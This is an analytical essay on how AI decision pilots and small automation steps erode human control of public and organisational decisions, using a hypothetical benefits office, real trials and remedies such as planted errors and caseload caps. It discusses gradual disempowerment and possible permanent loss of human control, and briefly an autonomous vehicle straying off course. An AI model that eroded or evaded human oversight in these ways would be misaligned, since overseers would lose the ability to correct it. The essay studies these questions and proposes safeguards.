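In January 2026, Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled drugs. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can make the whole decision, without a doctor approving each renewal first. The trial relies on an agreement that relaxes the usual rules. Utah's 2024 AI law limited such agreements to 12 months, with one possible extension.

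The benefit is obvious for a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. The review of 250 cases is also a real threshold, which the French trial lacked, but 250 cases are too few to reliably detect rare errors. If doctors find no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 120 in every 10,000. Doctronic had also reported that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, but that figure measures agreement on a different task, and easy cases can account for most of it.

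American federal agencies can also run trials under lighter rules. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, and people receive notice and can opt in or out where possible. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to pilots where practicable.

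The exemption covers AI that makes a decision as well as AI that mainly informs one, so a benefits agency could use it to test software that refuses claims. The exemption makes sense for a test on 50 volunteers, where a full assessment might cost more than the test, but the memorandum sets no limit on how many people a test can involve or how long it can last. An agency that tests software on 40,000 claimants for two years without an impact assessment would finish the trial without some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to continue.

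### Trials that public bodies ended

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tested Smart Check, software that picked out welfare applications for officials to investigate more closely but did not refuse any itself. The city had spent years trying to make it fair, and had adjusted it after early tests showed bias against applicants with a migrant background. It then ran the software on about 1,600 real applications and compared the results with its caseworkers' own selections.

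A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that the software led to more investigations than the caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems. It was also biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the trial that November. It could do this fairly easily because its caseworkers had never stopped doing the work and the software had failed at the task the city had bought it for.

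A court ended another trial before it had properly started. The region around Marseille and Nice wanted to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools. The CNIL objected in 2019 that staff with badge readers could do the same job, and in February 2020 an administrative court annulled the plan, partly because pupils could not freely consent. The decision did not depend on how accurate the cameras were, because the court was considering whether the schools could use the system at all.

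Illinois's child welfare agency stopped using software it had bought to score reports of abuse in 2017, after the software rated thousands of children as almost certain to suffer death or serious injury while missing some who did die. Public opposition can also end established systems. In an activist's account, *La lutte contre les caméras de surveillance est un combat*, Vogel (2026) counts more than 80 American localities that have cancelled, rejected or switched off automatic number plate readers. But most of these cases probably involved ordinary contracts, so they are weak evidence about trials.

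### Do temporary laws expire?

Temporary laws were common long before AI, and many outlived their original expiry dates. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was meant to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act a sunset clause, which ends a permission on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

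Legislatures can also make an experimental law permanent before its evaluation is finished. In 2007 France began a planned three-year trial of a new income benefit, the RSA, in some of its departments. Parliament adopted it nationally in December 2008, months before the final evaluation appeared. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has argued that legislators often run such experiments without a sound method for judging them.

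These cases are well known because the laws lasted, so they don't show how often temporary laws expire. The record of the Medicare agency's innovation centre, which also runs WISeR, gives a better idea of how often pilots last. In its first decade the centre tested about 50 new ways of paying for or delivering care, and only four met the legal conditions for expansion. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would end four newer models early. Hardly any of these trials involved AI, and those that didn't qualify for expansion didn't necessarily stop at once. Still, the centre's record is very different from that of the anti-terrorism laws.

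The law probably explains part of the difference. A sunset clause forces a vote in both settings, but it doesn't determine who has to prove what. An innovation centre model needs evidence about cost and quality to continue, and the agency's chief actuary must certify the spending figures. A legislator voting on an expiring security power usually has no such figures, and may fear being blamed if the power lapses and an attack follows.

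### The case for running trials

Without trials, it is hard to see how anyone would discover that a prohibition was mistaken. If Utah had never allowed software to renew a prescription, its records would show no harm from software, but they would also not count the patients who fell ill because they couldn't get an appointment, so the ban would look safer than it was. Trials can also vindicate human decision-makers, as Amsterdam's did.

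An agency can learn a good deal without handing over any decisions if it runs software on real cases alongside its staff and only the human decisions take effect. Utah could have compared software with doctors on 10,000 past renewals before the software renewed any prescriptions. But such a test can't show how people respond to the software. Doctors in the WISeR states may now propose fewer injections because they expect a refusal, and patients may tell software things they would not tell a doctor, or withhold things they would. To learn about these responses, an agency eventually has to let the software act on a small number of real cases.

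### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The US Defense Department is about to start a trial and could still improve its conditions. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment, within six months, of an AI-backed system for classifying military information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that if the pilot succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, which first make a piece of information secret. Historically, only specially designated officials have had the authority to make these decisions.

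The wording does not specify how much the department would hand over. A reference could record what officials decide, leaving the decisions with them. The wording could also mean that the system proposes a label and an official confirms it, or that the system assigns the label alone.

The Air Force, which developed the system, says that under the present process officials work with outdated tools, make many errors and often classify too much, and that the department has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees that over-classification is a problem. But he warns that AI could misclassify information faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many harmless releases. He also questions how short the pilot seemed.

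The pilot could most easily show that the system is fast, but that would reveal little about whether it labels documents correctly. A better test would give the same 1,000 documents to two officials and the system, each working separately. If the officials agree on only 800, nobody should expect the system to agree with either of them on 950. A panel could then judge the disputed documents without knowing who had chosen which label. It could count secrets marked too low separately from harmless papers marked too high, since the first kind of error can expose an operation. The department could decide before the trial starts how many errors of each kind would end it.

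The Air Force's top civilian official is in charge of the pilot, so the service that built the system will have a large say in judging whether it has succeeded. An evaluator from outside the Air Force would have less reason to favour a particular result.

The department would also need to keep some officials classifying documents without seeing the system's label, even after a successful trial. Once the system is the only authoritative reference, staff will treat its label as the correct one. An official who disagrees will appear to be wrong, and the system's measured accuracy will approach 100 per cent whether or not its labels are right.

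## How small steps add up and become hard to reverse

The mechanisms described so far can all operate in one office, and each can make the next more likely. Suppose a law requires a caseworker to decide every claim for a hardship grant, except in urgent cases. A benefits office with nine caseworkers works under this law for five years, and nobody amends it. At the start, caseworkers spend 30 minutes on each claim. Most claims clearly qualify or fail, but 1,000 a year are close enough that a caseworker could decide them either way.

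The office makes one change a year. After each change, caseworkers can alter the outcome in 20 per cent fewer close claims than before.

| Year | What the office changes | Minutes per claim | Close claims a caseworker can still settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1 | Software summarises each file | 26 | 800 |
| 2 | Software recommends an outcome | 22 | 640 |
| 3 | Software fills in the amount and the reasons | 18 | 512 |
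| 4 | Managers label more claims urgent, and software decides those | 16 | 410 |
| 5 | A three-month trial of approving claims in batches of ten becomes routine | 13 | 328 |

After five years, caseworkers can alter about 33 per cent of the outcomes they could alter at the start (0.8 to the fifth power). An auditor who compared each year only with the one before would find losses of 200, 160, 128, 102 and 82 claims. The office could truthfully report that the losses were shrinking, even though each change removed a fifth of what was left.

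### When the five changes overlap

The multiplication is safe if somebody measures the 80 per cent afresh each year, among the claims that caseworkers can still settle. An agency would more likely test each change by itself, find that it affects 200 of the original 1,000 claims, and multiply the results. That works only if the changes are independent, meaning that each is equally likely to affect a claim whether or not the others do. Otherwise the same five test results are compatible with very different totals:

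| How the changes relate | Close claims a caseworker can still settle |
|---|---|
| All five affect the same 200 claims | 800 |
| All five affect the same 150 claims, and each also affects 50 others | 600 |
| The changes are independent | 328 |
| Each affects a different 200 claims | 0 |

Some overlap is likely. A claimant with irregular earnings and two hospital stays has a long file, which is hard to summarise and slow to check. Overlap reduces the total loss but concentrates it on people with complicated lives.

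Changes can also reinforce each other. Suppose the summary omits something important in 200 close claims. A caseworker with 30 minutes opens the file and finds the omission in 150 of them, so she loses only 50 claims to the summary. Once she has 13 minutes, she stops opening files and loses all 200. Testing the summary in the first year would not have revealed most of this harm, nor would testing the shorter time on claims without summaries. If reinforcement made the five yearly losses 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 per cent of what remained, caseworkers would end up with 164 claims.

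The problem can be hard to see in the office's records, and managers may even use those records to justify the next change. The office's lawyers classify the summary software as assistance because a caseworker still decides, so nobody assesses it. Caseworkers who see only the summary accept 98 per cent of the recommendations. Managers take this as proof that the software is accurate and again cut the time allowed for each claim.

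### Why one step leads to another

The arithmetic doesn't explain why an office that takes one step would take the next. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) gives several reasons why a decision that is acceptable in itself can make a worse one more likely. The paper is mainly about legislation, and one of its examples is whether gun registration could lead to confiscation. Four of the reasons also apply to the benefits office.

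One decision can make a later one easier to carry out. A gun register, for example, makes it easier for a government to confiscate guns later because it records where they are. Suppose the benefits office must spend €300,000 on digitising its files before any software can read them. Summary software costs another €50,000 and saves €400,000 in staff time, so the office digitises the files and buys the software. Software that recommends outcomes also costs €50,000 but saves only €200,000, which would not have justified digitising the files. Since they are already digital, the office buys this software in the second year, even though its managers' priorities have not changed.

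People's attitudes can change as well. According to *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, people tend to assume that an existing rule probably has a sound justification, and they then accept other proposals with the same justification. A caseworker who joins the office in its third year sees a recommendation on every screen and reasonably supposes that somebody checked whether software should make recommendations, when the office bought the software because the files were already digital.

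People often let small changes pass because objecting to each one takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Suppose the office starts with 30 minutes per claim and cuts that by 15 per cent a year. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, the third cut makes careful checking impossible, though it is no larger than the cuts staff had already accepted. The time falls to about 13 minutes after five years, and a proposal to make that reduction all at once would probably have started a dispute.

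Volokh's fourth mechanism is political momentum. People judge which side is winning by recent victories and are reluctant to join a losing side. If the caseworkers' union fights the recommendations in the second year and loses, its members may see little point in fighting over pre-filled forms in the third.

Fear of momentum can also do harm. A union that foresaw all this might oppose the summaries in the first year, even if its members would find them useful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this inefficient because people block a good compromise for fear of what will follow it. One remedy is to pair the proposal with something the other side wants. For example, the office could introduce summaries together with a guarantee of 30 minutes per claim.

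### Slopes that stop

One objection is that people predict slippery slopes far more often than they slide down them. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article that defends slippery slope arguments, claims only that one step makes the next more likely, not that it makes it inevitable or even highly likely. If each of the office's steps had a 70 per cent chance of leading to the next, an office that took the first would have only a 24 per cent chance of taking all five. Most such offices would stop before the fifth step, but the first would still be risky if offices that never took it almost never reached the same outcome.

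In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that forecasts of gradual decline include feedback that accelerates change but neglect feedback that slows it, such as resistance. He points to the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

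Public institutions have also tightened rules. The EU's Court of Justice did so for credit scoring in its SCHUFA judgment, and Congress did so for autonomous weapons waivers. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare software.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is the closest real case to the imaginary office. From 2016 the government used software to compare the income benefit recipients had reported with averages calculated from their yearly tax records. It demanded repayment from people who couldn't explain the difference. Officials had previously done more to check such discrepancies with employers. The averages were often wrong for people with irregular work. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, while facing a court challenge, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

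These cases show that institutions can reverse course, but in most of them the people affected could see what had happened to them. The Australians knew their debt notices were wrong, and the writers could read the studios' proposals. By contrast, a claimant whom the benefits office refuses in its fifth year gets a letter with a caseworker's name on it. She cannot tell that a caseworker with the full file and half an hour would have approved her. The known reversals are therefore weak evidence about changes that nobody outside an organisation can see. Nobody has counted those changes, so it is also hard to know how many continue.

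A rule can also stay in place while the people it relies on become less able to exercise judgment. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), an engineering lead interviewed about a retail bank where they worked described a firm policy that a person must remain in the loop for every AI system. The same interviewee said that employees who hand their core thinking to AI lose the skill and can no longer evaluate its output. This is one person's impression of one bank.

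### Why going back gets harder

In the first year, the benefits office could reverse its change by cancelling a software licence. By the fifth year, it has four caseworkers instead of nine, because claims take less than half as long. If it restored the 30 minutes at once, those four could decide only about 44 per cent of incoming claims. If hiring and training five more people took six months, the backlog would exceed a quarter of a year's claims, and families would wait longer for emergency money. A manager who cared about claimants might well keep the software for that reason alone.

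Social scientists call this lock-in. Jedlička explains that it often comes from sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others, rather than from the technology being better. The office comes to design its forms, budget and performance targets around 13 minutes per claim. In the setter model, the caseworkers' fallback has become so bad that they will accept worse proposals than before. A private insurer in the same position would also have to worry about faster competitors.

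Organisations can start losing skills before machines are good enough to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If managers expect software to take over a task, they spend less on training people to do it, and ambitious workers learn something else. The shortage of skilled people then becomes a reason to automate, even if the forecast was too optimistic.

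The supply of future experts is a particular concern. An interviewee in financial analytics told Bosch and colleagues that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but juniors less effective, because juniors don't understand the systems well enough to check its output. A company could respond sensibly in the short term by hiring only seniors, and find ten years later that it had trained no replacements.

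### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

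The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network), so the true effect could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate. In the second period, the centres chose at random which examinations would use AI (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*), so doctors could not have caused the drop by saving the AI for their hardest patients.

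But the comparison between the two periods was not randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution about blaming AI alone. A heavier workload in the second period, for example, could also have made doctors miss more growths. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing out growths, and that habit might be easier to undo. The study did not test whether their detection rate recovered with practice.

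Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. But the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about the same kind of software.

Both effects are plausible. A doctor who sees the software mark a growth she overlooked immediately learns what to look for, while one who waits for the software to mark growths gets less practice at searching. Both doctors still look at the whole bowel. A caseworker who reads only summaries doesn't see the evidence, and she may never learn which of her decisions were wrong. She could easily lose more skill than the doctors did, but we can't tell how much from the colonoscopy results.

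### Plans to release the human gradually

Many engineers who build AI into products expect to reduce human control in stages. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including defence, banking, cars and telecommunications. Nearly all treated a human in the loop as the present default, and many anticipated a move to a human on the loop. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles supported keeping people in the loop at first, but said that as confidence in a system grew, engineers could see how to "incrementally release the human". Interviewees in education technology, software modernisation and driver assistance described a similar path.

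The sample was small, and the researchers chose it for variety, so it can't show how common this expectation is. The plan is also not reckless in itself, because a company that tests each stage and openly decides to proceed is delegating deliberately. But the consultant had seen engineers give an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle strayed off course after its third obstacle, until a fail-safe shut it down.

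His team could spot the failure because they could see a vehicle going the wrong way. In an office that decides claims, a wrong refusal looks the same as a correct one. Confidence can therefore grow because nobody has noticed any errors, while the people who might notice them get less practice.

Some legal limits hold. An architect at a defence surveillance company told the researchers that national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, and that this law, rather than the technology, prevents looser supervision. But he thought the law would change quickly in an active conflict.

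### From one office to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to function. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate.

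If AI did most of this work, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. Competition is enough to cause this even if no AI system seeks power, because companies and countries that insist on human control fall behind those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that parts of society can influence each other. Voters can demand laws that protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against such laws and on changing public opinion. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, and to draft and interpret those laws. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose control over their future and might even die out, and it concedes that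 nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Thousands of officials limit what a government can do by using their discretion in reserved decisions. A caseworker who knows her files, for example, can notice that a new instruction is cutting off people who plainly need help, and she can object or refuse to apply it. A law that still requires officials like her to sign decisions, but not to know the cases, removes much of that limit.

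Critics doubt that a whole society would drift this far. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people largely as onlookers and expect AI to spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, China and the European Union regulate it very differently. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect governments with advanced AI to predict and suppress it. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, but concedes that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

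The claim that a loss of influence is permanent needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules and take authority back. It argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The benefits office has lost influence, but it could still regain it by hiring five caseworkers and accepting the backlog. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that deferring to AI is harmful only if it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values.

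Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected in a lecture that people who expect AI to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment by now, given what today's systems can do (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This is a fair point against confident forecasts of mass unemployment. It is a weaker argument about real authority, because people can lose authority and keep their jobs, as the four remaining caseworkers have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems, subtle reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. Until human control is measured directly, the lack of visible disempowerment is weak evidence for either side.

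The argument is stronger for single organisations than for civilisation as a whole. Robodebt and the reported practices at Cigna show organisations letting software do work that people were supposed to do. The claim that such changes will add up to a permanent loss of control everywhere rests mostly on reasoning and historical analogy.

### The dispute over an open handover

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. If AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than human decision-makers,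 insisting on human control means accepting avoidable deaths. Critics replied that this reasoning is a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to "turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

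Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and that he insisted AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

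All three executives say they reject handing society over to AI, so their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Ball may describe the disagreement better in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and the lecture behind it. He argues that many people in the industry expect AI to take over running institutions because they think it's inevitable, whether or not they think it's good.

Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. This useful distinction is difficult to apply to reserved decisions. Summarising a claim, recommending an outcome and filling in a form are all tasks. But software that does all three for every claim in a region strongly influences who gets public money, even though nobody decided to give it a governing role.

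An open handover would give people a proposal to accept or reject, but the managers of the benefits office never face that choice. They could agree with Altman, Wang and Amodei that people must stay in control and still approve the summaries, recommendations, pre-filled forms, urgent queue and batches of ten.

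## Rules and measurements that keep a decision with humans

A promise to keep people in control would not have stopped any of the benefits office's five changes. Someone would have needed to check after each change whether caseworkers could still alter the outcome. Remedies exist for all the mechanisms, but researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others. Bengio and colleagues list human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents and acknowledge that the evidence for them varies considerably in maturity.

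| Mechanism | Remedy | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definitions | Apply the law to any tool that strongly influences outcomes | Courts have begun to ask about influence, but seldom measure it |
| Scores and summaries | Have officials record a judgment before seeing the AI's | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| AI-written options | Have officials sketch their own option first | Few direct tests |
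| Routine approval | Plant known errors among the cases | Strong as a measurement, with some evidence that it improves vigilance |
| Routine approval | Cap caseloads, and require equal explanations for accepting and rejecting | Mostly indirect evidence |
| Speed exceptions | Log each use, count them and set an expiry date | Practical experience, no good experiments |
| Lasting pilots | End them by default and keep a comparison group | Comparison groups are very well tested, end dates much less so |
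| Lost skills | Require regular practice without AI | Some evidence of skill loss, little on how much practice prevents it |

### Legal tests based on influence

The EU Court of Justice looked at a score's influence, asking whether a lender "draws strongly" on it. California's rule instead sets conditions for the reviewer, who must have enough knowledge, do the analysis and have the authority to change the result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that also requires the reviewer to be in a fit state to do the job and to want to do it properly. A tired recruiter whose manager resents delays could meet California's conditions on paper but fail these other two.

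Influence is fairly easy to measure. A regulator could have a bank test outcome sensitivity on 200 borderline files by giving two officers the same file with opposite recommendations. If the officers reach different outcomes on 60 files, outcome sensitivity is 30 per cent, give or take about six points. The 400 readings, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours of staff time. A large bank could easily afford this every year, but a small landlord could not.

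The main drawback is uncertainty, because a company can't measure a tool's influence on its staff until they use it, and the influence may grow as they come to trust it. A law could deal with this by presuming that any tool that scores people or recommends outcomes is covered unless the company shows otherwise. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data.

Rules can also cover the earlier steps that shape a human's decision. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 now focuses on the weapon and its operator, so software that draws up target lists can escape its strictest checks. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, because lawmakers worry about AI-generated target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and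 Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

An official who writes down her own answer before seeing the software's can compare the two. Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in two experiments in which participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before making a judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

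In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a nutrition task with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were only shown the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so office staff given the choice would probably reject them.

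A study of specialists was less encouraging. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays using an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer apparently made them more attached to it. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, specialists who had recorded a correct estimate still sometimes dropped it for the AI's wrong one.

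The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer first. A benefits officer probably would, because she may have been reading only a summary, while a radiologist has to look at the X-ray in any case. If the summary takes her three minutes and the file takes twelve, having to answer first quadruples her reading time. The remedy also fails if she types "refuse" into the first box without opening the file, so the agency would have to check how good the first answers are.

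Judging first should also help when the software proposes options. A battle manager who sketches a rough plan before seeing the software's list has a fallback if she dislikes everything on it. But the experiments on judging first mostly used fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about how people develop plans.

### The override rate

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the software, but that rate alone doesn't reliably show how much control humans have. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention, and two reviewers with the same rate can work very differently.

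Suppose software recommends accepting or refusing each of 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each override 30 recommendations, but one catches 28 of the errors and the other catches three.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 30 | 30 |
| AI errors caught | 28 | 3 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 2 | 27 |
| AI errors approved | 22 | 47 |
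| Wrong outcomes in total | 24 | 74 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 3 per cent. The careful reviewer cuts the number of wrong outcomes from 50 to 24, while the careless one raises it to 74, so her applicants would have been better off without a reviewer. Her 30 overrides are barely better than random ones, which would correct 1.5 errors on average.

A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If a regulator required a 3 per cent rate, the careless reviewer would already comply. A conscientious reviewer using software that made only five errors would have to reject at least 25 correct recommendations to reach the target.

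The useful figures are the share of errors a reviewer catches and the number of correct recommendations she rejects. Here, the careful reviewer catches 56 per cent of errors and the careless one catches 6 per cent. An organisation can't calculate either figure from the override rate because it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. It could have an expert re-examine some of the approved cases, but errors are rare among them. In a sample of 100 from each reviewer, the expert would find about two errors for the careful reviewer and five for the careless one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

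### Planted errors

Planting known errors solves this problem. If the organisation adds 20 wrong recommendations to each reviewer's 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer should catch about 11 and the careless one about one. At ten minutes per case, the planted errors add three hours and 20 minutes to 167 hours of work, or 2 per cent. Anthropic used the same method with 1,053 Claude Code testers, who stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands it planted.

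For decades, airports have used software that inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener about it after she has responded. This lets managers score each screener and makes apparent threats less rare. In a 2007 follow-up to the experiment on rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that several attempts to stop people missing such targets failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback did work, and people kept searching well when targets became rare again.

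The bursts made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects. A reviewer who has just seen many planted errors may therefore reject more recommendations, wrong and correct ones alike, so an agency has to count both kinds of rejection.

Planted errors also test people only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. In 2015, undercover investigators got mock explosives or weapons past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. The airports had been inserting threat images into X-rays for years. The failures suggest that good scores on familiar images are weak evidence that screeners will catch someone who hides things elsewhere. They don't show that the inserted images were useless, because the investigators tested whole checkpoints, including searches of passengers. A benefits agency would do well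 to build its planted cases from mistakes that claimants have exposed on appeal, and to keep adding new ones.

A refusal planted as a test must never reach a real claimant, and a planted target must never reach a weapon. An army would have to run such tests in exercises, where officers know that nobody will die.

### Caseload caps and equal explanations

Even a well-trained reviewer will fail these tests if she has no time to look. Faas and colleagues gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the system was prone to or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops collected participants' impressions and did not establish which approach finds the most errors.

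Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, proposes hard caps on the number of cases a person may review in a day, a ban on approving cases in batches, compulsory rotation between types of task, and limits on how fast organisations adopt AI. Naito argues on theoretical grounds that output will outgrow any fixed human capacity to check it, and that better models can't offset the growing losses as long as they make some errors. The second claim goes too far, because an office that handles 40 cases with an error rate of 5 per cent can expect two errors, while one that handles 400 with a rate of 0.4 per cent can expect 1.6. But the proposal applies only to fields where mistakes have very serious consequences and no mechanical check exists, and a cap is a reasonable precaution in those fields.

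Federal rules in the United States allow one person to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which works out at nearly five minutes a slide. Congress passed the underlying law in 1988 after press reports that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. The rules also require a second reading of at least a tenth of the slides marked negative, and yearly tests on slides with known answers. Because laboratories must do all three, it is hard to tell how much the cap contributes by itself.

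Capping the number of cases each reviewer handles creates a queue unless the agency adds staff. An agency that receives 400 cases a day and can't hire enough people to check them all could ask lawmakers to require human review only for refusals. If 80 of the 400 recommendations are refusals, two reviewers can give each one ten minutes, and software can approve the rest. This would change the rule openly, and it would suit benefits better than security clearances, where a mistaken approval can be the more dangerous error.

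Officials who use the Home Office's IPIC tool must explain why they reject its recommendations but not why they accept them. To make accepting and rejecting equally demanding, the Home Office could pick a random tenth of an official's decisions, after she has made them, and ask her to explain those. With 60 recommendations a day, she would write roughly six explanations however many she rejected. The Home Office would lose most of its written reasons for rejections, though it could ask her to tick a short code for each rejection.

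The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in a laboratory study that people made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That supports making reviewers answer for the accuracy of their decisions, whichever way they decide. Showing reviewers an explanation of the software's reasoning is more popular but has less support. Naito cites a review of 35 studies that found such explanations did not reduce automation bias. Reviewers could have a chatbot write their reasons, so somebody would have to question them in person about a few of those reasons.

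### Exceptions that expire and pilots with a comparison group

For speed exceptions, the most useful number is the share of all decisions made under the exception. In the air defence example, a monthly count would have shown early that faster missiles were bringing more decisions under the exception. The rule could also require a new approval once the share passes, say, 15 per cent. Logging takes little effort because the software already has data on when it acted alone. Each entry should record how much time the officer had, or "urgent" may come to include cases that could have waited an hour.

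If an exception has an expiry date, somebody has to ask whether it is still needed, but legislators can renew it out of habit, as they have with temporary security laws. So an end date for a pilot works best with a written standard for continuing it, like the one Medicare's innovation centre has to apply.

The city council testing software for emergency rent support could have set a rule that the trial ends after a year unless the software's error rate is no higher than the caseworkers'. It would have to assign requests to software or caseworkers at random, and have a panel judge a sample of the decisions without knowing which were made by software. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 5 and 3 per cent, the panel would need to judge about 1,500 requests from each group. The council would also have to keep funding the two vacant caseworker posts, because the trial can't end by default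 if nobody is left to do the work.

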